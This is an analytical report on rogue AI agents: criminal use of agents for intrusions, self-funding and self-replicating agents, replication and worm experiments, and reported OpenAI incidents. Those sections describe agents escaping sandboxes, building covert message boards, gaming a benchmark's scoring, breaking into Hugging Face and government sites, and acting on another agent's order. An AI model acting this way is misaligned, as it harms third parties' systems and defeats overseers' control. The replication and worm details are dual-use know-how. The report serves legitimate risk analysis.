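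Anthropic found similar speed among suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. One of these affiliates, which Anthropic tracks collectively as GTG-50014, broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organizations in about 34 hours. These tokens can give access to an account without a password. Agents did nearly all of this work. In another break-in, the attackers used one stolen token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The operators typically gave the agent a general goal and let it examine the systems, write programs and keep trying until it was finished. The operators themselves may often not have understood the victim's systems.

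The hacktivist GTG-50029, apparently working alone, broke into at least 14 of 42 organizations, which included political parties and media outlets. The hacktivist's agents took about 140,000 records from one platform for managing political campaigns, and some of those records revealed people's political opinions.

State-linked operators have automated different parts of their work. GTG-20006, which Anthropic links to the Russian group Midnight Blizzard, used agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware and, if so, to rewrite it until they no longer did. A person still chose each target. GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators that included two undergraduates, ran thirteen agents on a schedule to collect public military and government material. Its agents also searched security products for unknown flaws while the operators were away, but an operator was usually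 involved when the group broke into a network.

These were the most notable cases that Anthropic found over eight months, so we can't infer from them how well a typical criminal agent performs. They do show that agents can do serious harm with little supervision. Anthropic adds that humans have kept the decisions they care about most, such as whom to attack and how to make money from the results, and that a person directed every step of some of the worst break-ins. An agent's autonomy makes attacks faster and cheaper, but the damage also depends on who the victim is and what the attacker finds.

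### How modest the agents were

An agent and its operator together cause a victim's losses, so large losses alone don't show that the agent was capable. How well early rogue agents performed when nobody was correcting them is a better test of the claim that they have modest capability.

GTG-1002's agent did poorly on this test because it invented results that people then had to check. knaithe's agent also did poorly because it chose a target before checking that the attack could work. Operators were also using models weaker than the best available. In the cyber cases it investigated between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but none of its more capable Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic attributes this partly to the safeguards on Fable and Mythos, though it can only count misuse that it detects.

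The newer agents appear more capable. GTG-10007's agents found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, and the operators confirmed them in their own laboratory. GTG-50029 used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software behind many websites, and the attack worked on at least four sites. Anthropic writes that no operation depended on an entirely novel technique, which can still be true because a new flaw may be of a familiar kind. Defenders who recognize the kind of flaw may still have no patch for it.

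The agents in the best-documented cases of 2025, and knaithe's agent, can therefore fairly be described as modestly capable. The most effective criminal agents of 2026 were more capable than that, even though they ran on models that were not the strongest of their time. The table includes the ShinyHunters affiliates as an example.

| Case | What the human supplied | What the agent decided | What succeeded | What stopped it | Was the agent's capability modest? |
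|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002 | Methods, cover story, ongoing direction | Ways in, data to steal, ransom amounts | Data theft, from perhaps 17 or more organizations | Account bans | Partly: skilled at many tasks, but under direction |
| GTG-1002 | Targets, custom software, approval at key points | Most technical steps between approvals | A handful of about 30 intrusions | Account bans | Partly: fast, but it invented findings |
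| knaithe | One recovered instruction, search tools, prepared attack instructions | Which products and machines to attack, and when to give up | Nothing in the autonomous session | The targets' settings | Yes |
| Thai finance ministry | Access, custom malware, stolen passwords, folders to search | Small steps in exploring the systems | Exploration of ministry systems; no evidence of data theft | Unclear; researchers warned the authorities | Probably, though the logs show only simple tasks |
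| Symantec's honeypot | Instructions, about 74 tools, hijacked models | Nearly everything, according to the instructions | Nothing observed | The honeypot never ran the tools | Unknown |
| ShinyHunters affiliates (GTG-50014) | General goals, stolen credentials | How to explore systems and extract data | Data theft from many organizations, sometimes within hours | Account bans | No |

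## Agents released to fund and copy themselves

Unlike criminals, who launch agents to take something from a victim, a few developers have launched agents whose main purpose is to keep themselves running. An agent that can pay its own bills and start copies of itself could keep running after its operator loses interest in it, or even after the operator tries to stop it.

So far, people have given such agents money, machines to run on, accounts that require a person's details, and repairs when something breaks. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranks agents by how much of this support they can do without. An agent at level 1 stops when its sponsor stops paying. At level 2, it earns at least as much as it spends, but its host can still shut it down. At level 3, it can copy itself to other machines faster than anyone removes the copies, and at level 4 it can also revise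 its own strategy and code when conditions change. Qu and colleagues argue that the parts needed for level 4 already exist separately. Nobody has yet shown them working together for long.

### Spore.fun

Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala Network, which rents out computing power for cryptocurrency, launched Spore.fun on 25 December 2024. For *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed Spore.fun's original agent on the social network X for four months, examined the agents' transactions and interviewed two of the developers.

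Each agent first issued a memecoin, a cryptocurrency that people buy mostly as a joke or a bet. The agent promoted the coin on X and paid for its computing with money that traders put into it. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the software created a child agent with its own wallet, its own coin and a slightly altered copy of the parent's settings. An agent whose coin did not reach that value within a set time, such as 14 days, had to shut itself down and send any remaining money to a common fund.

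The reproduction rule worked as its designers intended. The family tree lists thirteen descendants over four generations, but by 18 May 2025 only the original agent was still running. Its coin was worth $1.1 million in total, and its wallet held about $114,000.

The agents did not need to do useful work, because their income came from speculators. Hu and Rong found that public excitement could matter more to a new agent's prospects than anything in its code. The agents' income fell when the memecoin craze faded.

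The agents also needed their developers to fix problems, and without those fixes the experiment would probably have ended much sooner. Automated traders, which the developers called snipers, bought up the supply of each new coin as soon as it appeared, and this ruined an early generation of launches. The developers wrote a patch that spread the money over seven possible launches, but buyers complained, and a later version tested several coins before announcing one.

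Each Spore.fun agent ran inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. This kept people from taking the agent's keys or secretly changing its instructions. But the agents were only partly released, because the developers had a kill switch and X could suspend an agent's account or demand a verified phone number.

### Automaton

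On 17 February 2026, Sigil Wen announced Automaton, software from his organization Conway Research that anyone could download. According to CryptoRank, he wrote on X that it was the first AI to pay for its own existence, improve itself and copy itself with no person involved.

The user writes a first instruction, and the software creates a cryptocurrency wallet for the agent. SourcePulse's *automaton by Conway-Research* describes how the agent then works in the usual loop, with tools for running programs, registering web domains and making payments. A scheduled process also checks the wallet. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* explains that the agent cuts its spending when the balance runs low and the loop stops when the balance reaches zero. A successful agent can create a child agent and give it some starting money, after which the child must earn enough to keep itself running.

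The agent can buy computing without a person's help from Conway Cloud, which rents out servers and access to models in return for stablecoins, cryptocurrencies that track the value of an ordinary currency such as the dollar. The service requires no account or proof of identity. An agent that buys everything there relies on a single supplier instead of its operator. In February 2026, Bankless considered the service unproven at a meaningful scale.

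Conway Research says an automaton needs no human operator and adds, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." On the same page, Wen reports that he has bought more servers to give automatons more homes.

Wen gave his reasons in an interview on 19 February. According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), he thinks it is safer to develop autonomous AI openly than in secret. He also expects agents to eventually outnumber people as models become cheaper to run. Publishing the code lets outsiders study the design, but it also lets anyone launch an agent, and it doesn't show what existing agents are doing.

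Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied "Bro, this is wrong", as EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* reports. According to Bankless, he objected that such agents lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI, so people would take longer to notice and correct what an agent was doing. He wanted Ethereum to supply guardrails for agents instead. Nader Dabit, a software developer, defended the project, arguing that progress in cryptocurrency has usually come from odd experiments whose value nobody saw at first.

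Buterin's objection holds even if most automatons fail. A rule that stops every agent without income favors agents that make money, whether through honest work or fraud. Dabit's defense is stronger for agents tested in a closed environment than for agents that trade with strangers.

### Registered agents and earning agents

Automaton had more than 18,000 registered agents within days of its launch, according to an article on the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC's website. Nobody appears to have documented an agent that covered its own costs for any length of time. TBPN Digest reports thousands of agents running and using up $1,000 in server credits within minutes, but Wen was vague about which of them earned anything.

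A registration is weak evidence that an agent is running. Automatons register on Base, a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together), through a standard for listing agents called ERC-8004. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined more than 170,000 ERC-8004 registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Only 15 percent of those on Base had a valid description file and at least one working service address, compared with 3 and 4 percent on the other two. One percent of the wallets on Base owned more than half of the agents registered there, so a large count may reflect a few people registering in bulk. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes another study's similar findings as "registration-heavy but operationally shallow".

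Payments are better evidence than registrations. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured payments on Base through x402, a system that lets software pay for services automatically. Over 30 days in the summer of 2026, 84,314 sellers received a total of $639,049, in payments averaging about five and a half cents.

### Illustration: a day's running costs

An agent running an open-weight model on its own rented A100, a powerful processor for AI, would pay $24 to $48 a day, based on Air and colleagues' price of $1 to $2 an hour. The average x402 seller in Jin and colleagues' data received about 25 cents a day, so the agent's costs would be roughly 95 to 190 times that income. All the x402 payments on Base together would cover the costs of between 440 and 890 such agents.

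This comparison is rough. Many sellers may not be autonomous agents, and a few may earn far more than the average. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) points out that payment records alone cannot distinguish real demand from operators paying themselves, so the true income may be lower. But agents can also earn money outside x402. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about $29 a day, which is enough for the cheaper processor but not the more expensive one.

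The processor is also only part of the bill. Qu and colleagues write the condition for self-funding as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

where E[R] is expected revenue over some period and the costs are for running the model, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. An agent that works only occasionally could save money by paying a vendor for each call to a hosted model, but the vendor could then cut it off.

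Savings can matter more to an agent than steady income. If the original Spore.fun agent's $114,000 kept its value, it would be enough to rent an A100 for six and a half to thirteen years.

An agent can finish a paid task and still lose money on it, and Qu and colleagues note that no comprehensive test measures revenue and running costs together. In August 2026, *Internalising the Identity Primitive* described an agent on a blockchain whose bills a patron had paid. The project had added automatic charges for the agent's upkeep, but the paper described an agent that earned enough to cover its own costs as "not yet realised".

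### Copying only the files

An agent can copy itself without copying the model. An OpenClaw agent differs from others only in a few text files totaling about 50 KB, and everything else is public software. *ClawWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one file for the agent's personality and values, another for its working rules, and others for its memories and skills.

In scaffold-only replication, the agent opens an account with a hosting service, installs OpenClaw on a server there, uploads its files and starts the copy. The copy calls a model that someone else hosts. A user might ask for this innocently, and the agent could do it overnight with the user's hosting account. This becomes a problem when nobody is watching the copy, or when it makes more copies without being asked.

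Models from early 2026 can easily carry out the technical steps. Some hosting is free, and the user may have given the agent a credit card, so money is less of an obstacle than it seems. A quiet copy is hard to notice because it looks like any other web application that calls a language model.

A copied agent depends on companies that can stop it. The hosting service can close its server, the model vendor can refuse its calls, and a payment company can block its card. These controls weaken if the agent can switch to another vendor or an open-weight model. Small changes to an agent's files could make some copies better at spreading, and those copies would become more common whether or not anyone intended it.

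Instruction text can also spread among agents that are already running. In a closed test by Zhang and colleagues, it passed from one OpenClaw agent to the next for up to five steps.

### Copying the model as well

An agent that copies its model's weights no longer depends on a vendor, but it has to move far more data. In experiments that Air and colleagues at Palisade Research published in May 2026, the largest model tested took up about 119 GB, more than two million times as much as the OpenClaw files. The agent also had to break into the machine that would hold the copy.

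Most runs used two isolated environments on one server, with the agent in one and a vulnerable web application in the other. The agent had to find the flaw, obtain login details, take control of the target, and install the model and the harness there. With open-weight models, a helper agent did the copying, because a single agent tended to run out of context. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

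Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs (33 percent), excluding 11 runs in which it refused the task. Counting those refusals as failures lowers the rate to 27 percent. The higher figure is the better measure of what the model can do, since an operator can try again after a refusal, but it overstates how often the model succeeds when given the task.

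Anthropic's Claude models improved quickly on the same task. Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of runs. Opus 4.5 reached 16 percent that November, and Opus 4.6 reached 81 percent in February 2026. Nearly all the improvement was in the steps that follow the break-in. Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target in all 37 of its runs but produced only 6 working copies, while Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 of 36 runs and produced 29.

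The Claude models installed a Qwen model instead of copying themselves, because they had no access to their own parameters. Air and colleagues use these results to estimate what open-weight models will be able to do once they catch up.

Qwen3.6-27B also carried out the chain of three break-ins in 2 hours and 41 minutes, across rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, with a different flaw in each target. This single successful run shows that a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed. In separate tests with a larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19 percent on the first target, 9 on the second and 6 on the third. The targets differed, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that the copies were worse attackers.

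The experiment was easier than real conditions in several ways. Each target had one simple flaw and stored login details where the agent could find them, which real web applications rarely do. The prompt gave the agent the target's address. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to search the internet for a machine that was reachable, vulnerable and equipped with a graphics processor (GPU) large enough to run the model. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main obstacle. They measured whether models can copy themselves when told to, and did not test whether a model would do so unprompted.

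### A worm that runs on stolen computers

A second experiment required less of each target machine. For *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm (a program that spreads from machine to machine) that uses an open-weight model small enough to fit on one GPU. The worm examined each machine and worked out an attack for it, whereas traditional worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so patching a few flaws can stop them.

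Copies of the worm on machines without a GPU, including small connected devices, sent their requests to copies of the model on infected machines that had one. If one of those machines became unavailable, the requests went to another. The operator therefore had no computing bill, and closing one account or server would not stop the worm.

Guan and colleagues ran the worm fifteen times for seven days each on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. On average, it gained administrator access to 23.1 machines and started a working copy on 20.4 of them. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original. Three of the machines had flaws that became public after the model's training ended. The worm read published advisories to learn how to exploit these flaws, and succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts.

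Individual attacks were much less reliable than these totals suggest. The model succeeded in 44 percent of its attempts to take control of a machine, and the rest failed mostly because it wrote faulty attack code. But when one copy failed, another could try the same machine later. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, multiplies the success rates for finding a flaw, exploiting it and making a copy, and gets a success rate of about 37 percent for a complete attack. Qwen3.6-27B's rate was similar, but the two tasks were too different to compare directly.

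People also did more of the work than the phrase "fully autonomous" suggests. The model kept making mistakes when it tried to install itself, so Guan and colleagues built tools that handled most of the installation. With those tools, 88 percent of the machines it had taken over received a working copy. In the main runs, a shared pool of processors hosted the model, so the worm did not have to get its own model running on each GPU machine. In a separate test with real GPUs, it managed to do so in 69 percent of attempts.

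Every machine on the network had at least one flaw, and none had antivirus or similar defenses. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the study is stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can stay hidden. It adds that defenders can still cut off the worm's routes by dividing up networks, canceling stolen passwords, isolating infected machines and patching flaws.

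### Illustration: how many attempts a copy needs

If each copy makes n attempts to create another before someone removes it, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, it leaves n × p new copies on average. To replace itself, a copy therefore needs at least 1/p attempts, or three at Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of one in three. A successful attempt takes 30 to 60 minutes. If a failed one takes as long, the copy must survive for between an hour and a half and three hours.

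The result depends heavily on which of Air and colleagues' success rates we use:

| Test | Successful runs | Attempts needed per new copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, without refusals | 16 of 48 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, counting refusals as failures | 16 of 59 | 3.7 |
| Larger Qwen model, first target, without refusals | 9 of 47 | 5.2 |
| Larger Qwen model, third target, without refusals | 6 of 94 | 15.7 |

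Even at the best of these rates, an agent that makes three attempts to copy itself fails at all of them about 30 percent of the time. If every copy made exactly four attempts, the population would grow by a third each generation on average, but a line started from a single copy would still have about a 43 percent chance of dying out. An operator who launched five separate lines would cut the chance of losing them all to about 1.5 percent. Human backing therefore helps even an agent that can copy itself, because a person can restart it if its line dies out.

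The calculation also assumes that suitable targets are always available. If only one machine in a hundred were a vulnerable GPU server, an illustrative figure, the agent would have to check about 300 machines for each new copy. Checking a machine takes much less time than attacking one, but the searching would give defenders more to notice.

### Doing without the operator

Money is probably the easiest kind of support to replace, because an agent doesn't have to earn it. The worm used stolen computing power, and Spore.fun's agents got their money from speculators. Hu and Rong also describe Truth Terminal, a social media agent that asked for money and received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen.

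Accounts are harder to replace when a company checks its customers' identities. An agent can open a cryptocurrency wallet without giving a name, and services such as Conway Cloud provide servers and models on the same terms. But an agent that depends on X for its audience still needs a phone number, and one that steals an account can lose it when the owner notices.

Repairs may be the kind of human help that agents would find hardest to do without. Spore.fun's agents did not solve the sniper problem themselves, but Guan and colleagues saw their worm rewrite its own code a few times to get around security controls, without being told to. Surviving for months would take many such changes, and Qu and colleagues warn that an agent's changes to itself can break things that used to work.

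An agent may also depend on people without being under its operator's control. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents whose keys are held in sealed hardware that even their operator cannot access. Such an agent stops when it runs out of money, but anyone can revive it by sending more, so a stranger could keep it running even if the operator wants it gone.

Qu and colleagues expect early operators to avoid this arrangement, because most will want a share of the profits. An operator might have all the copies share one wallet, or make each copy send the operator part of its surplus. With a shared wallet, the operator could stop the copies from running by withdrawing the money, unless they had found another way to pay for their computing.

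## Whether deliberate launches come before accidental ones

Criminals and developers have launched rogue agents on purpose, and at least one person has done so as a joke. But in the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into other organizations' computers, although nobody at the company wanted them to. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind the worst break-ins, so no criminal could have rented it. Anyone who claims that deliberate launches come first has to account for these accidents.

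### The argument for deliberate launches

An agent goes rogue by accident only if some flaw makes it act against its operator's wishes, and developers try to train such flaws out. Someone who wants a harmful agent can type in a harmful goal, as ChaosGPT's operator did in 2023. Bengio pointed out later that year that people would probably give AIs goals in ordinary language, so almost anyone could give a malicious one, even if the AI understood it imperfectly.

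A deliberately launched agent also has nothing to escape from, because it starts on its operator's server with an internet connection and whatever accounts the operator has given it. The agents in Air and colleagues' replication experiments at Palisade Research had similar help. Without such help, an agent would have to adopt the goal of copying itself, find a suitable machine and, if its developer kept the parameters secret, steal them too.

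Very few people need to be willing to launch a harmful agent for it to happen. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that when many people have access to a powerful technology, one of them is enough to cause great damage, and that this person may be reckless rather than malicious. They mention an estimate that sociopaths and psychopaths make up about 3 percent of the population. That figure is of limited use here because hardly any of them will ever launch an agent, but the argument holds with far fewer people. If ten million people are able to run a capable agent and one in a million of them is willing to launch a harmful one, there will be ten launches. A launch need not lead to a catastrophe, because defenders will also have capable models.

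We already know why people would deliberately launch a rogue agent. Thieves want money, intelligence services want secrets, and ChaosGPT's operator seems to have wanted an audience. Ideology is a less certain motive. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Google co-founder Larry Page, who considers AIs humanity's rightful heirs, and the AI scientist Richard Sutton, who thinks we shouldn't resist being succeeded by them. These are opinions about the distant future, and neither man is known to have released an agent, but one person with a server who shares such a view could act on it. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect some people to want revenge after AI has destroyed their livelihoods, and others to demand autonomy for a chatbot they have grown fond of.

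Together, these points make a good case that deliberate launches are easy and that somebody will attempt them, but they don't yet show that such launches come before accidental ones. Bengio called deliberate construction the fastest route to a rogue AI, but he was asking how long it would take once the recipe for superintelligent AI was known. He described the unintended routes as a broader and less well understood set. *Superintelligence Strategy* likewise lists deliberate release alongside accident.

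Bengio's ranking is plausible if malicious people know how to build the same models as everyone else. In practice, a developer runs its newest model in training and testing before outsiders get access, if they ever do. During that time, the developer can have an accident with the model, but a criminal would have to steal it to launch it.

### The Hugging Face breach

This is roughly what happened at OpenAI, which was training several research models for internal use only in May and June 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents running on these models got around their restrictions. Many worked in sandboxes with no internet access and no permitted way to communicate with each other. But they could reach the internal server they installed software from, and on 12 May one agent left a note there asking the others for a missing file.

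Other agents came across such notes and began leaving their own, so the server became a message board. Agents also found ways to reach the internet through it and told each other how. By 4 July they were using the server so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI's staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and then resumed testing. The people in charge of the repair did not know what the message board was or how much the agents relied on it.

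The test that led to the breach was ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those may have no known solution. By 8 July, stuck agents had set up a new message board. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93 percent were among the 198 unsolved ones.

The agents then looked for solutions on other companies' systems. One took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, because it might have held answers from an earlier test, but the agent found nothing useful. Others used leaked login details and previously unknown flaws to run programs on dozens of servers at Hugging Face. They took a limited amount of private data and obtained passwords for several internal systems.

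METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study the risks of advanced AI, independently examined the agents' behavior. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents were involved between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, the agents had developed a method of cheating that worked across ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it, because they had read that a correct answer alone would not be enough. But OpenAI's version of the program required only a correct answer. Many agents already had an answer that would have counted, and the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

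Some agents recognized the activity as an unauthorized attack and stayed out of it. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover them, but it continued after another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. That other agent had no authority to give the order, which would come from the operator in the case of a human-launched agent.

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. OpenAI describes the episode as evidence that agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

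This is true of the attack on Hugging Face, but people had directed a good deal of what led up to it. The test required the agents to hack something. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first statement that it had also reduced the models' tendency to refuse such work, to measure what they could do. In later tests, the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by more than a factor of 100 when the models ran with the instructions and harness that ordinary ChatGPT users get. OpenAI had therefore assigned an aggressive task and left off most of the safeguards, much as a criminal operator would have, except that it wanted the hacking to stay inside the sandbox.

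The breach is thus an unintended case, but we can't conclude from it that agents with peaceful tasks are likely to start hacking.

### Agents looking for statistics

Better evidence on that point comes from Australia. On 19 June, three weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a website with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent retrieved both public and non-public data, read parts of the site's program files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

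In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized and confirmed that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorization during internal training and evaluation. The company had taken about twelve weeks to notify the agency that runs Medicare.

Whether the agent hacked the Medicare site is disputed. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reports that the site's own code directed visitors to an address that required no login, so the agent may simply have gone where the site sent it. However, OpenAI's notice to the agency described a way of making the server carry out instructions, and the agency's security staff confirmed that a vulnerability existed. Both accounts could be right, since the agent could have reached the address without bypassing a login and still done something there that visitors weren't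 authorized to do. On present evidence, the agent exceeded its authority, but it may have needed little skill to do so.

*Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) describes reported attacks on sites besides the Medicare one. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that works on AI oversight, reported that OpenAI's agents attacked the Australian health institute, a crime statistics agency in New South Wales, the University of New Mexico's digital library, and Data USA, which collects American government statistics. It linked two of these attacks to the same group of agents that broke into Hugging Face. The agents were looking up data for tasks unrelated to security, and tried hacking when they couldn't get it from the public pages.

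A second investigation supports this account of the agents' tasks, though it found less evidence of successful break-ins. The security company Asymmetric spent 48 hours examining public records of the activity. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026), in *Rogue Agents Investigation*, found searches for prescription figures, trade figures and university statistics. They also found requests for files that might reveal how a website worked, and attempts to make a database return more than it should, but could not confirm that any of these requests or attempts succeeded. The agents got into unfinished versions of several websites, where the data seems to have been public anyway. Some records were missing or inaccessible, so Majid and colleagues could not rule out that the agents had accessed sensitive data.

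Nolan reports that Transluce had strong evidence of possible hacking attempts from March 2026 onward and weaker evidence from November 2025. Transluce also found signs of activity in mid-September, including failed attempts to break into a cryptocurrency exchange, after OpenAI had introduced stricter controls. OpenAI's published account of the Hugging Face breach begins only in May.

### Where the argument was too optimistic about accidents

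The argument for deliberate launches compares a person who types in a harmful goal with an AI that develops one by itself. OpenAI's agents had harmless goals, to pass a test or find a figure, but would use harmful means to achieve them. OpenAI traced some of this behavior to training. Attempts to find hidden files and probe the limits of tools became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and the training process then reinforced them.

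Bengio had described much the same danger in 2023. In his scenario, an agent adopts a harmful subgoal, such as seizing more computing power, to achieve a goal its operator considers harmless. This kind of accident requires only a hard task and a capable agent with too little respect for limits. The agent doesn't have to turn against people in general, and most of OpenAI's agents seem to have had no purpose beyond the test or, later, helping the other agents with it.

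An agent also did not have to escape as far as the argument implied. The agents at OpenAI could attack other companies while their model kept running on OpenAI's computers, so they did not have to steal its parameters or find and pay for other computers. They did have to get past the sandbox, which was hard. But OpenAI had already given them a very capable model and a large amount of computing power, both of which a criminal would have had to buy or steal.

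The remaining part of the argument is that many people could launch an agent and some have a reason to. This is still strong, but developers and their customers also run a very large number of ordinary agents, any of which might go wrong.

### Illustration: rare failures in many sessions

Suppose that each session of an agent has the same small probability p of leading to a break-in that nobody wanted, and that the sessions are independent. The probability of at least one such break-in in N sessions is

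1 − (1 − p)^N

The term (1 − p)^N is the probability that every session goes well, and it shrinks toward zero as N grows. The table shows the result for two made-up values of p.

| Number of sessions | If p is 1 in a million | If p is 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% |
| 100 million | Almost 100% | 63% |
| 1 billion | Almost 100% | Over 99.99% |

Making each session a hundred times safer greatly reduces the chance of an accident, but running a hundred times as many sessions raises it back to about what it was. OpenAI found the Medicare incident while reviewing what Information Age quotes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Over one billion sessions, the chance of an accident would be one half if p, the chance per session, were about 1 in 1.4 billion. No developer can test an agent thoroughly enough beforehand to show that its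 failure rate is that low.

Real sessions are not independent, partly because they may share a cause, such as a model that training has made prone to cheating. Suppose a model is equally likely to have a failure rate of 2 in a million or to never fail. The average rate is still 1 in a million, but the probability of an accident in a million sessions falls from 63 to 43 percent, because there is a 50 percent chance that the model never fails.

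One agent's misbehavior can also spread to others. At OpenAI, an agent left a note that others found, and eventually about 1,200 agents took part. Such spreading doesn't change the probability that at least one agent starts misbehaving, but it makes the resulting accident much bigger.

The same formula applies to deliberate launches, with people in place of sessions. If ten million people each have a one-in-a-million chance of launching a harmful agent in a given year, at least one launch is practically certain. Large numbers make both deliberate and accidental launches likely, so we can't tell from them which will come first.

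For that we need to compare the rates. If launches happen at random at an average rate of L per year and accidents at a rate of A, independently of each other, the probability that a launch comes first is L / (L + A). The ten million people in the example produce ten launches a year. Let there also be a billion ordinary sessions a year:

| Chance of an accident per session | Accidents per year | Probability that a launch comes first |
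|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 9% |

The answer goes from very likely to very unlikely as the accident rate changes by a factor of 100, which is about the difference OpenAI measured between its test setup and its ordinary one. Nobody knows either rate well enough to choose a row. The calculation also assumes that deliberate launches and accidents become possible on the same date. If developers have a model for six months before criminals do, accidents with that model can start happening six months earlier.

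### What counts as coming first

In 2025, the suspected state group GTG-1002 used an AI agent to break into government agencies. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the later June incident the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. That description is right only if it leaves out attacks that people directed.

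By date alone, deliberate launches came well before accidental ones. ChaosGPT ran in April 2023, and by the summer of 2025 the extortionist GTG-2002 was using an agent to help steal files. Someone who thinks accidents came first can fairly object that ChaosGPT harmed nobody, and that GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 supervised their agents, which makes those agents tools rather than rogue AIs.

If we count only agents that ran largely unattended and got into other people's systems, neither deliberate nor accidental launches clearly came first, even by a few months. The knaithe session of May 2026 was unattended but did not break into any systems. The fast, loosely supervised thefts that Anthropic described happened around the same time as the activity that Transluce traced to OpenAI.

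Lowering the standard for accidents does little to show that they came first, either. AI systems have pursued their goals in unwanted ways for at least a decade. In a well-known example that OpenAI mentions, a program playing a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. This was an early form of the behavior at Hugging Face, but the program was not a language-model agent and could do no harm outside the game. If it counts, so should the computer viruses that people have released on purpose for decades.

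### Frequency, harm and supervision

How often each kind occurs is harder to determine than when it began, partly because we first have to decide what counts as one incident. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI admitted its agents had also used wikis, which many people can edit, as message boards. The Express Tribune (2026) describes six outside investigations that together found more than ten other sites, and one researcher said he had identified 18. The activity was closer to spam than to hacking. We could count it as one incident, one per website, or one per agent, and we have the same choice with the Hugging Face breach, which involved 1,200 agents.

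Small accidents are almost certainly more common than deliberate launches, because ordinary agents vastly outnumber criminal ones. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list while carrying out its user's request. The user had not approved this and the agent could not undo it. Unreported mishaps like this must happen all the time. They are a nuisance to the people affected, but defenders need no special plan for them.

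Among publicly known break-ins, deliberate cases outnumber accidental ones. Anthropic's sample of 832 banned accounts includes about 54 whose holders used Claude to move between machines inside a network, though many of them may have supervised every step. Both kinds of case can go unnoticed, so we can't assume that accidents are more undercounted. OpenAI did not document the Medicare incident until almost two months after it happened, and only because it went back through old runs. Other developers may not have looked. A ransom note alerts the victim to a crime, but some criminals steal quietly, and those who run open-weight models have no vendor watching them.

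Deliberate use has clearly done more harm so far. Criminals stole data from many organizations and used some of it for extortion. In the accidental cases, Hugging Face had to repair its systems and replace passwords, and the Medicare incident apparently exposed no patients' records. But these victims may have been lucky, since OpenAI's agents had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers and could have done much more damage.

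Luck partly explains why the agents did limited harm, but the main reason is that they were after test answers and had no use for most of what they could reach. A criminal with the same access would have found uses for it. The breach shows how capable an accidental rogue agent can be, and why the same capability would be worse in an agent that someone launched to steal or destroy.

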